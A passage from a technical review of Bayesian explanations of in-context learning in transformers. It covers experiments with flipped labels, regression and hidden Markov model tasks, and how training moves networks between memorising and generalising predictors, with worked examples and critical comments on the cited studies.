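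The small models are harder to explain. To ignore 32 flipped examples, the predictor above would need a prior for the flipped rule below one in 10³⁰, which might mean that the model lacks the rule altogether. However, Google's three PaLM models differ in size but have the same training data, and only the largest performed above chance when Lu and colleagues used "foo" and "bar" in a task about whether one sentence follows from another. The ideal posterior predictive depends on the training data, not on network size, so the three models cannot all match it, and an explanation has to include the smaller networks' limits.

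Kossen, Gal and Rainforth (2023), in *In-Context Learning Learns Label Relationships but Is Not Conventional Learning*, disputed the earlier interpretations of both experiments. They measured the probabilities that models gave to labels, for every number of examples that fitted in the prompt. Random labels made Llama 2 70B's predictions worse on all nine tasks. Smaller models' predictions usually got worse too, provided the models could do the task with correct labels. Accuracy sometimes hardly changed while the probabilities got much worse, which helps explain why Min and colleagues saw so little effect. They also used only 16 examples, and the effect of random labels grows with more. Since pretraining minimises log loss, the probabilities are more relevant to a Bayesian account than accuracy is.

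Kossen and colleagues then tried a task that could not have been in the training data. They took private messages between two of the authors and asked models who had written each one. Nearly all the models did better than chance, and their predictions improved with more examples. The training data may well have included other author-identification tasks, but the models could only have learned these two writing styles from the prompt, so recognition of a specific stored task cannot explain the results.

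Their other results are evidence against the view that the models are simple Bayesian learners. With flipped labels, models did better than chance, but their confidence levelled off below what they reached with ordinary labels. The predictor with a 9 to 1 likelihood ratio would soon have assigned the flipped rule a probability close to 1. When the rule changed halfway through the prompt, models gave more weight to the later examples, whereas a predictor based on one fixed rule would give every example equal weight.

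One could reply that text often changes subject, so a good predictor of text should expect rules to change, and would therefore favour recent examples and never become quite certain. This would explain both results, but without independent evidence of how often rules change in text, it is the kind of revision that made Anderson's sixth step worrying.

### Retrieving a task and learning one

*A Survey to Recent Progress Towards Understanding In-Context Learning* (2024) presents Xie and colleagues' framework as an explanation of skill recognition. In *Dual Operating Modes of In-Context Learning*, Lin and Lee (2024) argue that a single Bayesian predictor can both recognise old tasks and learn new ones. Their tasks are linear functions, which the prior arranges in clusters. Tasks near a cluster's centre are common, while tasks far from every centre are rare but possible. The examples change this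 prior by reweighting the clusters and shifting each cluster's centre towards the function that fits the examples.

A one-dimensional case shows why the two effects happen at different speeds. Suppose the task is to predict y = wx, with equally likely clusters centred at w = 1 and w = −1. Slopes vary within a cluster with a standard deviation of 0.1, and the predictor assumes noise in y with a standard deviation of 1. The prompt's true slope is 0.5, and to keep the arithmetic simple every example has x = 1 and y = 0.5. After k examples, the centre that began at 1 has moved to

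    (1 + 0.01k · 0.5) / (1 + 0.01k)

After ten examples, the odds favour the cluster at 1 by nearly 9,000 to 1, but its centre has only moved to 0.95. The predictor has in effect retrieved the nearest familiar task. The centre reaches 0.75 after 100 examples and 0.55 after 1,000, by which time the predictor has learned a slope that was very rare in training. Lin and Lee use "task retrieval" for the stage when reweighting dominates and "task learning" for the stage when shifting dominates, and both stages follow from the same application of Bayes' rule.

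A few examples in the prompt are sometimes worse than none. On LAMBADA, GPT-3's accuracy was 76.2% with no examples, 72.5% with one and 86.4% with several. Xie and colleagues had seen a similar dip in GINC and attributed it to the distracting format of the prompt. Lin and Lee show that retrieving the wrong cluster first can also cause a dip, but we can't tell from GPT-3's scores which explanation is right.

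Their account also predicts that wrong labels should help at first, while they point to a familiar task, and do harm later, once the predictor starts to fit them. Lin and Lee tested this by giving GPT-4 examples of a systematically altered version of addition and scoring its answers against both rules:

| Examples in the prompt | 0 | 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 | 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Error rate, ordinary addition | 75.0% | 36.2% | 33.9% | 49.3% | 79.3% | 85.1% |
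| Error rate, altered addition | 100.0% | 98.3% | 95.9% | 60.5% | 24.4% | 16.8% |

Two examples with wrong sums more than halved GPT-4's error rate on ordinary addition, presumably by showing that the task was addition. With eight examples, it mostly followed the altered rule. Lin and Lee also extended Min and colleagues' random-label experiment beyond 32 examples, using models that accept longer prompts, and found that errors eventually rose. They describe this pattern as previously unreported, although Kossen and colleagues had already found that random labels do more harm as prompts get longer.

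The reversal is good evidence against both pure recognition and the claim that labels don't matter. It is weaker evidence for Bayes' rule, since any learner that identifies the task quickly and fits the labels slowly would show the same reversal. Lin and Lee derived the shape of the curve from linear functions and did not calculate what an ideal predictor with GPT-4's training data would do.

All of these language models date from 2023 or earlier, and training after pretraining can change the results. Lu and colleagues found that instruction tuning, which trains a model on tasks phrased as instructions, made PaLM better at learning labels such as "foo" and "bar" but less able to follow flipped labels. Kossen and colleagues left out models tuned on human feedback, so their findings may not apply to current assistants.

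More recent theory treats recognition as one form of adaptation among several. *Context-Adaptive Inference* (Yao, Jia and colleagues, 2026) surveys prompting alongside statistical methods whose parameters vary with circumstances, and treats them all as ways of mapping a context to parameters. Wurgaft and colleagues object to earlier Bayesian accounts that describe in-context learning as a single predictor. Training determined whether their small transformers behaved as if only the training tasks were possible or as if new tasks were too. Networks trained on few tasks tended to behave as if only those tasks were possible. GINC had only five concepts, so models trained on it may have failed on new concepts because the training data was narrow rather than because of a general limit of in-context learning.

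## How closely small transformers match the ideal predictor

Nobody can calculate what an ideal predictor with GPT-4's training data would do, so experiments on large language models test only rough consequences of the Bayesian account. Researchers therefore also train small transformers on artificial tasks with a known posterior, which lets them compare the network's predictions with the ideal predictor's at every position. Feder and Urbanke's coins were a simple case. Harder tasks show more about how much inference a transformer can learn, and transformers fail at some of them.

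### Linear regression and the ridge estimator

In linear regression, the latent task is a list of weights, w. Each input x is a list of numbers, and its output is the weighted sum w·x plus random noise. The prompt contains several inputs with their outputs, followed by a new input whose output the network has to predict.

Suppose that each weight comes from a Gaussian prior with mean 0 and variance 1, and that the noise is Gaussian with variance σ². Put the inputs into a matrix X, one per row, and the outputs into a vector y. By Bayes' rule, the logarithms of the prior and the likelihood add:

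    log p(w | X, y) = −‖y − Xw‖² / (2σ²) − ‖w‖² / 2 + constant

The right side is quadratic in w, which makes the posterior Gaussian, with its mean at its peak. To find the peak, we minimise ‖y − Xw‖² + σ²‖w‖². Setting the derivative to zero gives

    posterior mean of w = (XᵀX + σ²I)⁻¹ Xᵀy

where I is the identity matrix. This is the ridge estimator, a standard method that fits the data by least squares but adds a penalty for large weights. In practice, statisticians often choose the size of the penalty by trial and error. Here the prior and the noise determine it.

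With a single weight, a noise variance of 0.25 and one example (x = 1, y = 1), the estimate is 1/1.25 = 0.8. Four such examples raise it to 4/4.25, or about 0.94. The penalty has the same effect as adding an imaginary example with x = 0.5 and y = 0, much as Laplace's rule adds two imaginary flips. Without noise, the penalty disappears and the ideal estimate is ordinary least squares. If there are fewer examples than weights, many weight vectors fit perfectly, and the posterior mean is the shortest of them.

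Garg, Tsipras and colleagues (2022), in *What Can Transformers Learn In-Context?*, trained a 12-layer transformer on noiseless linear regression problems with 20 weights. They used squared error instead of log loss, so the ideal output is the mean of the posterior predictive distribution, not the full distribution. On a scale where always predicting zero gives an error of 1, least squares reaches 0 after 20 examples, while the transformer's error was 0.02 after 20 examples and 0.0006 after 40. The transformer also stayed close to least squares with fewer than 20 examples, when even the ideal predictor makes errors.

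Memorisation cannot explain this accuracy. The network was trained on 32 million weight vectors, but predicting with whichever of them best fits the test problem would give an error of about 0.2. A network trained on only 10,000 weight vectors did about as well as the original network, even though the best of those would give an error of about 0.5.

Also in 2022, Akyürek, Schuurmans and colleagues proved in *What learning algorithm is in-context learning?* that a transformer can in principle compute ridge regression. They also found that trained networks approached the Bayesian estimator as they became wider and deeper. The claim that transformers learn near-optimal estimators in context comes from these two papers.

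The claim that small transformers match the ideal predictor is strongest for the exact setting in which they were trained. Garg and colleagues also tested their noiseless network on noisy outputs and found it fairly robust. But with more than 20 examples, noisy outputs fit no weight vector, so these prompts had zero probability in training and Bayes' rule gives no prediction for them. The test gives evidence about how the network generalises, but it can't show that the network matches the ideal predictor.

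When only three of the 20 weights were nonzero, a network trained on such problems did better than least squares and about as well as Lasso, a method that favours solutions with few nonzero weights. It had evidently learned that the weights were sparse. The ideal predictor could do better, because there are only 1,140 ways to choose three weights out of 20, and four noiseless examples almost always rule out all but the right one. Lasso generally needs more examples than that.

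### Bayesian wind tunnels

In *The Bayesian Geometry of Transformer Attention*, Agarwal, Dalal and Misra (2025) compared transformers' whole predictive distributions with those of the ideal predictor. They call their tasks "Bayesian wind tunnels" because the experimenter controls the conditions, as in a wind tunnel.

The first task uses a random one-to-one mapping among 20 symbols. After 12 pairs, eight outputs remain unused, so the ideal predictor gives each a probability of 1/8, or 3 bits of uncertainty. There are about 2.4 × 10¹⁸ such mappings, and the network trained on at most about ten million, so it could not have memorised them all. But the ideal rule is simple, since the network only has to track which outputs have already appeared.

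In the second task, the network tracks the hidden state of a hidden Markov model with five states and five symbols. Each sequence has new transition and symbol probabilities, which the prompt states at the start. At each symbol, the ideal predictor first adjusts its state probabilities for a possible move between states, then uses Bayes' rule to update them on the symbol. For example, in a simpler model with two states, the first state might have a probability of 0.8 and the chain might stay in its current state 90% of the time. The first step lowers the first state's probability to 0.74. If the next symbol is twice as probable in the second state, the second step lowers it to 0.59. Since the prompt gives the model's parameters, the task tests whether a network can track a changing state, rather than whether it can infer a rule from examples.

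Agarwal and colleagues mainly measured the average difference, in bits, between the network's uncertainty and the ideal predictor's. Transformers with about 2.7 million parameters had an error of 0.003 bits on the mappings and 0.000075 bits on the hidden Markov models. When the sequences were two and a half times as long as in training, the error on the hidden Markov models rose to 0.029 bits, which is still small.

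Two distributions can have the same uncertainty but differ in which outcomes are likely, so the researchers also compared the distributions directly. For the hidden Markov models, they report an average KL divergence of 0.00011 nats (one nat is about 1.44 bits) and an average total variation distance of 0.018. Total variation distance is the share of probability that would have to move to turn one distribution into the other. These figures cannot both be right for the same predictions, because a KL divergence that small allows an average distance of at most about 0.007. Either figure would mean a close match, but the discrepancy is a reason not to rely on the exact values.

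The third task was regression with three weights and noisy outputs. After six examples, the transformer's predictive distribution was within 0.034 nats of the ideal, while that of a same-size network without attention diverged from it by 0.22 nats. The fourth task, recalling which target had appeared with a given cue, tests memory more than inference.

For a comparison between architectures, Agarwal and colleagues trained four kinds of network:

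| Network | Error on mappings (bits) | Error on hidden Markov models (bits) | Recall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 0.007 | 0.049 | 100% |
| Mamba | 0.010 | 0.024 | 97.8% |
| LSTM | 0.009 | 0.411 | 0.5% |
| Multilayer perceptron | 1.85 | 0.40 | chance |

The multilayer perceptron received the entire prompt at once but had neither attention nor a memory that it could update step by step. Mamba compresses the past into a fixed-size state, and the current input controls how that state changes. On the hidden Markov models, Mamba had a lower error than the transformer in this comparison. That transformer was about the same size as the one that reached 0.000075 bits, but its error was about 650 times as large. The researchers had tuned the more accurate transformer for the task. A transformer can therefore achieve "exact" inference with the right settings, and attention is not the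 only way to get close to it.

The LSTM failed here, although an LSTM did better than transformers on Xie and colleagues' GINC data, which also came from hidden Markov models. GINC had only five fixed concepts, while here the probabilities changed with every sequence. Agarwal and colleagues think the LSTM failed because it had difficulty carrying probabilities through changing transitions. They also say that a different initialisation or more tuning might narrow the gaps, so the table shows what these networks learned under one training procedure.

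An attention layer computes a query for the current position, compares it with a key for each earlier position, and adds up those positions' values, weighted by how well each key matches. In the mapping task, the transformers' queries in later layers mostly matched the keys of possibilities not yet ruled out. Removing one particular attention head in the first layer harmed performance far more than removing any other. Late in training, the outputs of attention spread out along a curve ordered by the ideal predictor's uncertainty, as errors near the end of the sequence fell.

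Agarwal and colleagues also argue that the first layer gives each symbol its own nearly perpendicular direction. They report an average overlap (absolute cosine) of 0.052 between keys, against 0.082 for random vectors in 192 dimensions. But independent Gaussian vectors of that size should have an average overlap of about 0.058, so the keys are barely closer to perpendicular than random vectors. The removal experiments are better evidence because they show that the network depends on the part removed. It would take further argument to show that any of this geometry represents beliefs.

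### Choosing between kinds of rule

In those tasks, the network could learn during training what kind of rule to expect. In *Bayesian Wind Tunnels for Model Selection*, Dalal, Misra and Parekh (2026) made the kind of rule uncertain as well. Half their sequences used an arbitrary one-to-one mapping of the numbers 0 to 15, and half used a rotation, which adds the same number to every input and wraps round to 0 after 15.

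The first pair always fits some rotation, so it provides no evidence that the mapping is a rotation. If the second pair fits the same rotation, the odds in favor of a rotation become 15 to 1, because an arbitrary mapping would produce that output with a probability of only 1/15. A third matching pair multiplies the odds by 14, and the probability of a rotation reaches 99.5%. Each later match counts against an arbitrary mapping because such a mapping could have produced many other outputs, so the ideal predictor needs no separate preference for simple rules.

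A transformer with 2.8 million parameters learned this with an average error of 0.12 bits. Dalal and colleagues then replaced the numbers with arbitrary symbols, changed their meanings in every sequence, and stated the new order at the start of the prompt. The ideal answer is the same apart from the labels, but the error rose to 1.28 bits. A network with 316 million parameters did only slightly better, at 1.17 bits. When the arbitrary symbols kept the same meanings throughout training, the error was only 0.009 bits, so the changing meanings caused the difficulty. Another network learned to translate the symbols back into numbers perfectly, but a network that had to translate and then add was right only 18.6% of the time.

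Changing symbols did not reduce accuracy when the rule needed no arithmetic. In one such task, the structured mappings swapped symbols in pairs, so that if A leads to B, then B leads to A. The network distinguished these from arbitrary mappings with an error of 0.009 bits. It could also distinguish pair swaps from cycles of three, which shows that it had learned more than a preference for the smaller of two nested sets of rules.

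The network failed on rules of the form y = ax + b, with wrapping after 16, even with ordinary numbers. Its error was 1.11 bits, and a network nine times as large did no better. Dalal and colleagues suggest that finding a and b takes a deeper computation than training can produce. However, they did not try the gradual training schedule that helped with rotations. Without that schedule, the network needed 80,000 steps before it began to recognise rotations. The failure on y = ax + b may therefore be due to their training method rather than to transformers themselves.

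The Bayesian derivation applies both to the tasks on which the networks succeeded and to those on which they failed. A resource-rational account would need to predict which computations are hard for a transformer. The theory of what transformers of limited depth can compute may eventually provide such predictions, but Dalal and colleagues connect it to their results only informally.

### Identical predictions from different posteriors

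Even if a network's predictions match the ideal, they may not determine its implicit posterior. Aswadi and colleagues give an example with two weights and one observation, x = (1, 1) and y = 1. If the noise is negligible, the weights must add up to about 1, so any prior that treats them alike gives the posterior mean (0.5, 0.5).

Under a Gaussian prior, the posterior over the two weights has a single peak, at its mean. Under a prior that expects most weights to be zero, the most likely weights are (1, 0) and (0, 1), and the same mean lies between them, where there is little probability. For the new input (1, −1), the output is the first weight minus the second, so the Gaussian prior predicts a single peak at 0, while the other prior predicts one peak near 1 and another near −1. Both predictions average 0. A network trained on squared error, such as Garg and colleagues' network, outputs only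 the average, so it would output 0 under either prior.

Comparing full distributions resolves this example but not all others. The probability of heads on the next flip depends only on the mean of the posterior over biases. Before any flips, a fair coin, a uniform prior and the bag of 0.2 and 0.8 coins all give heads a probability of 0.5. After one head, the probabilities are 0.5, about 0.67 and 0.68, respectively.

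This is the idea behind predictive Monte Carlo, the method that Aswadi and colleagues used to recover a coin transformer's prior from its own continuations. For regression, it works as follows:

1. Start with a prompt, or with no examples to recover the prior.
2. Draw a new input at random and sample an output from the network's prediction.
3. Add the pair to the prompt and repeat, 56 times in their experiment.
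4. Fit weights to the completed sequence by least squares, and record them as one draw from the network's implicit posterior.
5. Start again from the original prompt until there are enough draws to show the distribution.

If the network's predictions form an exchangeable sequence, de Finetti's theorem guarantees a latent task, and an infinitely long continuation would reveal it. Stopping after 56 steps adds some error. With eight weights, a noise variance of 0.25 and 64 pairs in total, I estimate this error at roughly 0.07 per weight, which is small compared with the prior's standard deviation of 1.

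Aswadi and colleagues applied the method to regression, to draws from urns with 12 kinds of ball, and to Markov chains, in which each symbol depends on the one before. When training covered only eight regression tasks, the recovered prior was concentrated near those eight and looked nothing like the broad Gaussian they were drawn from. For prompts from a training task, the recovered posterior closely matched the exact one. The urns gave similar results. In the urn experiments, the recovered posteriors also changed as the number of training tasks grew, in a way that comparing predictions over 16 draws did not reveal.

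The method worked less well on regression prompts from a new task, where the recovered posterior matched neither the memorising predictor's nor the generalising predictor's. The network may have had a third posterior, or its predictions may have been too inconsistent for the draws to represent any posterior. Aswadi and colleagues could not tell which, because they had no computationally feasible test of the consistency that the method requires. The match was also looser for Markov chains, which have 90 free parameters. Part of that discrepancy may come from the reference, which left out the evidence in the first symbol of each eight-symbol prompt.

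### Gradient descent inside the prompt

A rival account describes in-context learning as gradient descent, the procedure that adjusts a network's weights during training. *Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent* (von Oswald, Niklasson and colleagues, 2022) showed that one simplified attention layer can carry out a step of gradient descent on a regression problem. The step improves an implicit estimate of w that exists only while the network processes the prompt, and the transformer's own weights stay fixed.

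The construction is easy to follow for a step that starts from w = 0. With step size η, the new estimate is ηXᵀy, and the prediction for a new input x is

    η · [ y₁(x₁ · x) + y₂(x₂ · x) + … + yₙ(xₙ · x) ]

Each earlier output is weighted in proportion to how well its input matches the new input. An attention layer computes this kind of weighted sum, with the new input as the query, the earlier inputs as keys and the earlier outputs as values.

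This account is compatible with the Bayesian one when the steps lead to the posterior mean. In Marr's terms, ridge regression is then the computational-level description and gradient descent is the algorithm. With a suitable step size, gradient descent on the penalised loss, ‖y − Xw‖² + σ²‖w‖², converges to the ridge estimate, which is the posterior mean. Without noise, gradient descent from zero on the ordinary squared error converges to the shortest weight vector that fits the data, which is also the posterior mean.

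A few steps of gradient descent may not reach the ridge solution. Suppose the noise variance is 1 and the examples carry four times as much information about one weight as about another, so that XᵀX is diagonal with entries 4 and 1. Ridge regression keeps 80% of the least-squares estimate for the first weight and 50% for the second. A single gradient step with η = 0.2 matches ridge on the first weight but keeps only 20% of the estimate for the second. A step large enough to match ridge on the second would set the first to twice its least-squares estimate. Akyürek and colleagues' finding that larger networks come closer to the Bayesian estimator is consistent with this, since a deeper network can perform more steps.

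With other priors, the two accounts can disagree no matter how many steps the network takes. Suppose the slope is either 1 or −1, with equal probability, and the noise variance is 1. After one example with x = 1 and y = 1, the posterior mean of the slope is 0.76. If y is 2 instead, the posterior mean is 0.96, and it can't exceed 1 for any y. Gradient descent from zero on the squared error, with or without the ridge penalty, would double its estimate when y doubles. A transformer trained on just these two slopes therefore has to learn something other than this kind of gradient descent to reach the lowest loss.

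Gradient descent on w also yields a single estimate, while the posterior predictive has a spread that depends on the inputs in the prompt. Agarwal and colleagues' regression transformer came within 0.034 nats of the full distribution. If it used gradient descent to find the centre, it must also have had some way to compute the spread.

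## Which tasks the model is optimal for, and why that changes during training

Garg and colleagues trained a network on only 10,000 weight vectors, but it could solve problems with new ones, unlike the ideal predictor for its training data. Without noise, one example is enough to tell which of the 10,000 vectors produced it, so the ideal predictor would make almost no errors on familiar vectors after the first example and would fail on new ones. Aswadi and colleagues' network, trained on eight weight vectors, was closer to this ideal.

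Each result fits a Bayesian reference, but the two references have different priors. Which one a network approaches depends on how many tasks its training data contain and how long it trains.

### Two priors for the same training data

Suppose an experimenter draws a finite set of latent tasks from a wider distribution and generates all the training data from that set. The memorising predictor is the posterior predictive under a prior that covers only the tasks in the set. The generalising predictor is the posterior predictive with the wider distribution as its prior. Both apply Bayes' rule exactly and differ only in their priors.

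For example, suppose that every share of red balls in an urn is equally likely, and that the experimenter happens to draw one urn with 20% red balls and one with 80%. Every training sequence comes from one of these two urns, and the experimenter puts each ball back before drawing the next. The prompt then shows five draws, three of them red. The memorising predictor compares the two urns:

    80% urn:  0.8³ × 0.2² = 0.02048
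    20% urn:  0.2³ × 0.8² = 0.00512

The first urn is four times as likely to have produced the prompt, so the posterior probabilities are 0.8 and 0.2. The probability that the next ball is red is 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68. The generalising predictor uses Laplace's rule and gives (3 + 1)/(5 + 2) = 4/7, or about 0.57.

A longer prompt can widen the gap between the two predictors' estimates. After 30 red balls in 50 draws, the memorising predictor gives odds of about a million to one on the 80% urn and predicts red with a probability of 0.80. The generalising predictor gives 31/52, or about 0.60. If the balls come from a new urn with 60% red, the memorising predictor's expected log loss on the next draw is 1.12 bits, worse than the 1 bit it would get by predicting 0.50.

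On the two training urns, the memorising predictor has the lower expected loss. Its advantage comes mostly from the early draws, because Laplace's rule also soon settles near 0.2 or 0.8. The advantage shrinks as the training set grows, because a prior over thousands of urns is hard to distinguish from a prior over all possible urns.

In linear regression with Gaussian weights, the generalising predictor is ridge regression. The memorising predictor averages the training weight vectors, weighting each by exp(−E/2σ²), where E is the vector's total squared error on the prompt and σ² is the noise variance.

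### The task-diversity threshold

Raventós, Paul and colleagues (2023), in *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression*, measured how many training tasks a transformer needs before it can solve new ones. They drew a fixed set of eight-dimensional weight vectors from a Gaussian distribution. Every training sequence used one of these vectors with fresh inputs and noise, so only the tasks repeated. The main network had eight layers and trained on 128 million sequences of up to 16 examples. The researchers compared its predictions with those of both ideal predictors, on the training tasks and on new ones.

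With up to about 64 training tasks, the network matched the memorising predictor and was nearly optimal on the training tasks but poor on new ones. With more tasks, it moved towards ridge regression. The memorising predictor also moves towards it as tasks are added, but the network did so with far fewer tasks and performed far better on new ones.

Raventós and colleagues then increased the number of sequences per task while keeping the tasks the same. With up to 16,384 tasks, the extra data made the network memorise the tasks better, as expected. With 32,768 tasks, it instead brought the network closer to ridge regression, even on the training tasks, where ridge regression has a higher loss than memorisation. The task-diversity threshold is the number of tasks at which the effect of extra data reverses. For a smaller network, it was between 2,048 and 4,096 tasks and did not change when training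 lasted four times as long.

The transformer's performance can't be explained by it memorising the training tasks but storing them imprecisely. To test this, the researchers replaced each training vector in the memorising predictor's prior with a small Gaussian cloud and chose the cloud width that worked best on new tasks. The transformer still did better than this predictor.

The threshold also rose more slowly with the number of weights in a problem than one might expect, given that the number of vectors needed to cover the space of tasks grows exponentially. It was roughly 2¹⁴ tasks for problems with 8 weights, 2¹⁵ for 16 and 2¹⁶ for 32. Weight decay, which penalises large weights in the network during training, lowered the threshold, while making the smaller network wider or deeper raised it.

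Raventós and colleagues called the result non-Bayesian because the training data define a prior, the finite set of tasks, and the network departs from the posterior predictive under that prior. One premise of the derivation does fail here, namely that training reaches the minimum of the expected loss. But ridge regression is the exact Bayesian answer under the Gaussian prior. An account of the result must therefore explain how training on a finite set of tasks leads a network to behave as if its prior covered tasks it never saw, when a lower loss was available.

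### Generalising first and memorising later

A network can also change from one kind of predictor to the other during a single training run. Singh, Chan and colleagues (2023) showed this in *The Transient Nature of Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers*, using images of handwritten characters. Each training sequence had eight labelled images followed by one for the network to label. Three of the eight showed the same character as the last image, so the network could find a match and copy its label. Each character also kept the same label throughout training, so the network could instead store the labels in its weights and ignore the eight labelled images.

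Singh and colleagues tested a network on two kinds of prompt to find out which strategy it used. In the first, they randomly labeled two characters 0 and 1, so only copying from the prompt could beat chance. In the second, no earlier image in the prompt matched the last one, so only stored labels helped.

Accuracy on the first test rose and then fell, while accuracy on the second slowly increased and the training loss kept falling. Earlier work with the same set-up had stopped after 500,000 steps, before accuracy on the first test peaked, whereas Singh and colleagues ran most of their experiments for 50 million steps. The decline was unexpected because copying alone could solve every training sequence. They suggest, but did not test, that attention always gives a little weight to the wrong images, so log loss continues to slightly favour using stored labels.

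Adding layers did not prevent the decline. Adding more characters slowed it, and L2 regularisation, a penalty on the squared size of the weights, seemed to stop it at moderate strengths, which suggests that copying needs smaller weights than storing labels. Singh and colleagues did not train language models, but they note that natural language has many rare words, and in their experiments a moderate mix of common and rare characters also delayed the decline.

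The same sequence occurs in regression, as Panwar and others first observed. Carroll, Hoogland and colleagues (2025), in *Dynamics of Transient Structure in In-Context Linear Regression Transformers*, studied it in two-layer transformers trained on between one and 32,768 tasks, and on an unlimited number. With an intermediate number of tasks, the loss on new tasks fell as the networks approached ridge regression, then rose as they turned towards the memorising predictor.

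Carroll and colleagues recorded every network's predictions on the same 512 sequences throughout training. They then drew each network's path using principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which a set of points varies most. The analysis did not use the two ideal predictors, yet the second direction it found corresponded to the difference between them. The first two directions accounted for only 27.5% of the variation, so the paths omit most of it, but they agree with direct measurements of the distance to each predictor. Aswadi and colleagues also report that the task-diversity threshold and the temporary generalisation reappear when they sample a network's implicit prior and posterior instead of comparing predictions.

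### Loss against complexity

A preference for simple solutions could explain why networks generalise early in training, but not why they stop. A preference for low loss could explain why they end up memorising, but not why they generalise first. Carroll and colleagues propose that training trades one against the other, and that the balance shifts as training goes on. Wurgaft and colleagues turned a similar idea into a formula and tested it in three settings:

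- In the urn setting, each urn has its own mix of 8, 12 or 16 types of ball, and the network predicts the next draw. The generalising predictor is Laplace's rule extended to several types.
- The regression setting follows Raventós and colleagues.
- In the classification setting, the network sees noisy items with binary labels, then a noisy copy of one of those items without its label. The generalising predictor compares this last item with the ones in the prompt. The memorising predictor compares it with the items in the training set and ignores the prompt.

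In classification, memorising gives a lower loss because the memorising predictor compares a noisy item with clean originals, while the generalising predictor has to compare it with other noisy copies.

In each setting, Wurgaft and colleagues trained networks on between 4 and 4,096 tasks. After a short initial period, the networks' predictions were close to one of the two ideal predictors or somewhere between them. Their model therefore treats a network's prediction as a weighted average:

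    prediction = p · (memorising prediction) + (1 − p) · (generalising prediction)

For the prompt with three red balls in five, a network with p = 0.25 would give red a probability of 0.25 × 0.68 + 0.75 × 0.57, or about 0.60. The model is hierarchical because p is itself the posterior probability, given the training data, that the memorising predictor is the right one of the two.

By Bayes' rule, the log odds of the memorising predictor are the evidence for it from training plus its prior log odds. Call the difference between the two predictors' average losses on the training data ΔL. An ideal learner would gain evidence ΔL from each sequence, or NΔL from N of them. Networks learn less efficiently. Their loss typically approaches its final value as a power law, so that the remaining gap after n steps is about A/nᵅ, with α between 0 and 1. Adding up these gaps over N steps gives a total proportional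 to N¹⁻ᵅ. Wurgaft and colleagues divide this total by the loss that an ideal learner would remove in one update, which gives the number of updates that N steps of training are worth:

    effective updates = γ · N^(1−α)

The constant γ absorbs A and other details of training. The evidence for memorising is then γN¹⁻ᵅΔL.

The prior comes from the assumption that networks favour simple solutions. The Kolmogorov complexity K of a predictor is the length in bits of the shortest program that computes it. The model gives each predictor a prior probability proportional to 2 to the power −Kᵝ, where β sets how heavily the network penalises complexity. The memorising predictor needs a table of all its training tasks, so it is usually the more complex one. Putting the two parts together gives

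    log odds of memorising = γ · N^(1−α) · ΔL − ΔK^β

Here ΔKᵝ is ln 2 · (K_Mᵝ − K_Gᵝ), the difference between the two penalties. Early in training the second term dominates and the network generalises. The first term grows with N while the second stays fixed, so if memorising has the lower loss, the network eventually switches to memorising.

The two predictors have equal weight when the log odds are zero. To find when this happens, set γN¹⁻ᵅΔL equal to ΔKᵝ, divide by γΔL, and raise both sides to the power 1/(1 − α):

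    N* = [ ΔK^β / (γ · ΔL) ]^(1/(1−α))

As an invented case, take α = 0.5, γ = 1, ΔL = 0.1 and a complexity term of 20. The fraction is 20/0.1 = 200, and the exponent is 2, so the crossover comes at 200² = 40,000 steps. The change is fairly abrupt:

| Training steps | 10,000 | 30,000 | 40,000 | 50,000 | 90,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Log odds of memorising | −10 | −2.7 | 0 | 2.4 | 10 |
| Weight p on the memorising predictor | 0.00005 | 0.06 | 0.50 | 0.91 | 0.99995 |

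Halving ΔL, the benefit of memorising, to 0.05 raises the fraction to 400 and moves the crossover to 160,000 steps, which makes the generalising phase four times as long. A learner with α = 0 and the original ΔL would cross over at step 200.

Adding training tasks delays the crossover in two ways. The table of tasks gets longer, which raises the complexity term, and the two predictors become more alike, which lowers ΔL. With enough tasks, N* exceeds any practical length of training. On this account, the task-diversity threshold is the number of tasks at which the crossover would come after training ends.

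### How well the formula fits

Wurgaft and colleagues fitted α, β and γ to the networks' predictions separately for each of 72 combinations of setting, network width, prompt length and task dimension. Each combination covered 11 training runs with different numbers of tasks. They used 80% of the conditions for fitting and kept 20% for testing. The formula's predictions matched the networks' closely, with a mean R² of 0.97 in regression, a mean agreement of 0.92 in classification, and a mean rank correlation of 0.97 for the urns.

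These scores are partly a result of the design, because where the two ideal predictors nearly agree, any average of them will fit a network that is close to either. A more demanding test compares the fitted p with the network's relative distance, which is 0 when the network matches the generalising predictor and 1 when it matches the memorising one. Wurgaft and colleagues did not fit the formula to this measure, yet the correlations were 0.98 or 0.99 in all three settings.

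The formula also needed all three constants. Without β, it penalised complexity much too heavily, and without α, it predicted memorisation far too early. β was smaller in a fit to wider networks, meaning that larger networks penalised complexity less and memorised more. This agrees with Raventós and colleagues' finding that a larger network can have a higher threshold. Singh and colleagues found the opposite with wider embeddings, as copying from the prompt lasted longer. But Wurgaft and colleagues widened the feed-forward layers, where earlier research suggests networks store much of what they memorise. Embeddings carry information for both strategies, and Singh and colleagues think widening them reduces competition between the two.

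Wurgaft and colleagues derived three further predictions:

1. For a fixed number of tasks, relative distance should follow an S-shaped curve when plotted against N¹⁻ᵅ. It did, although the curves often levelled off too soon.
2. Behaviour should change rapidly near the crossover. It appeared to, but the researchers calculated the rate of change from S-shaped curves they had already fitted, and such curves always change fastest near the middle, so this adds little to the first result.
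3. The time to the crossover should grow faster than in proportion to the number of tasks. To test this with urns, they trained a network on 256 tasks for 2 million steps and one on 512 tasks for 10 million. The crossover time did grow faster than the number of tasks, but in these two runs the networks memorised even more slowly than the formula predicted.

The third prediction seems to conflict with a result from Raventós and colleagues. In their smaller network, the step at which predictions came closest to ridge regression grew only as the number of tasks to the power 0.47. However, that step marks when the network starts to move away from the generalising predictor, not when it gets halfway to the memorising one. The formula can't predict that step, because in it the weight on memorising rises from the beginning.

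### What happens above the threshold

Raventós and colleagues concluded that, above the threshold, more training only brings a network closer to ridge regression. Wurgaft and colleagues dispute this. Their regression networks trained on 256 and 512 tasks kept generalising for all 100,000 steps, but the relative distance still moved towards memorising, because the networks approached both predictors but approached the memorising one faster.

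A small example shows how both descriptions can be true. Suppose the two ideal predictors are 10 units apart. A network starts 5 units from the generalising predictor and 10 from the memorising one, and later it is 4 units from the generalising predictor and 6 from the memorising one. It has moved closer to ridge regression, the generalising predictor, as Raventós and colleagues would say, but its relative distance has risen from 0.25 to 0.40.

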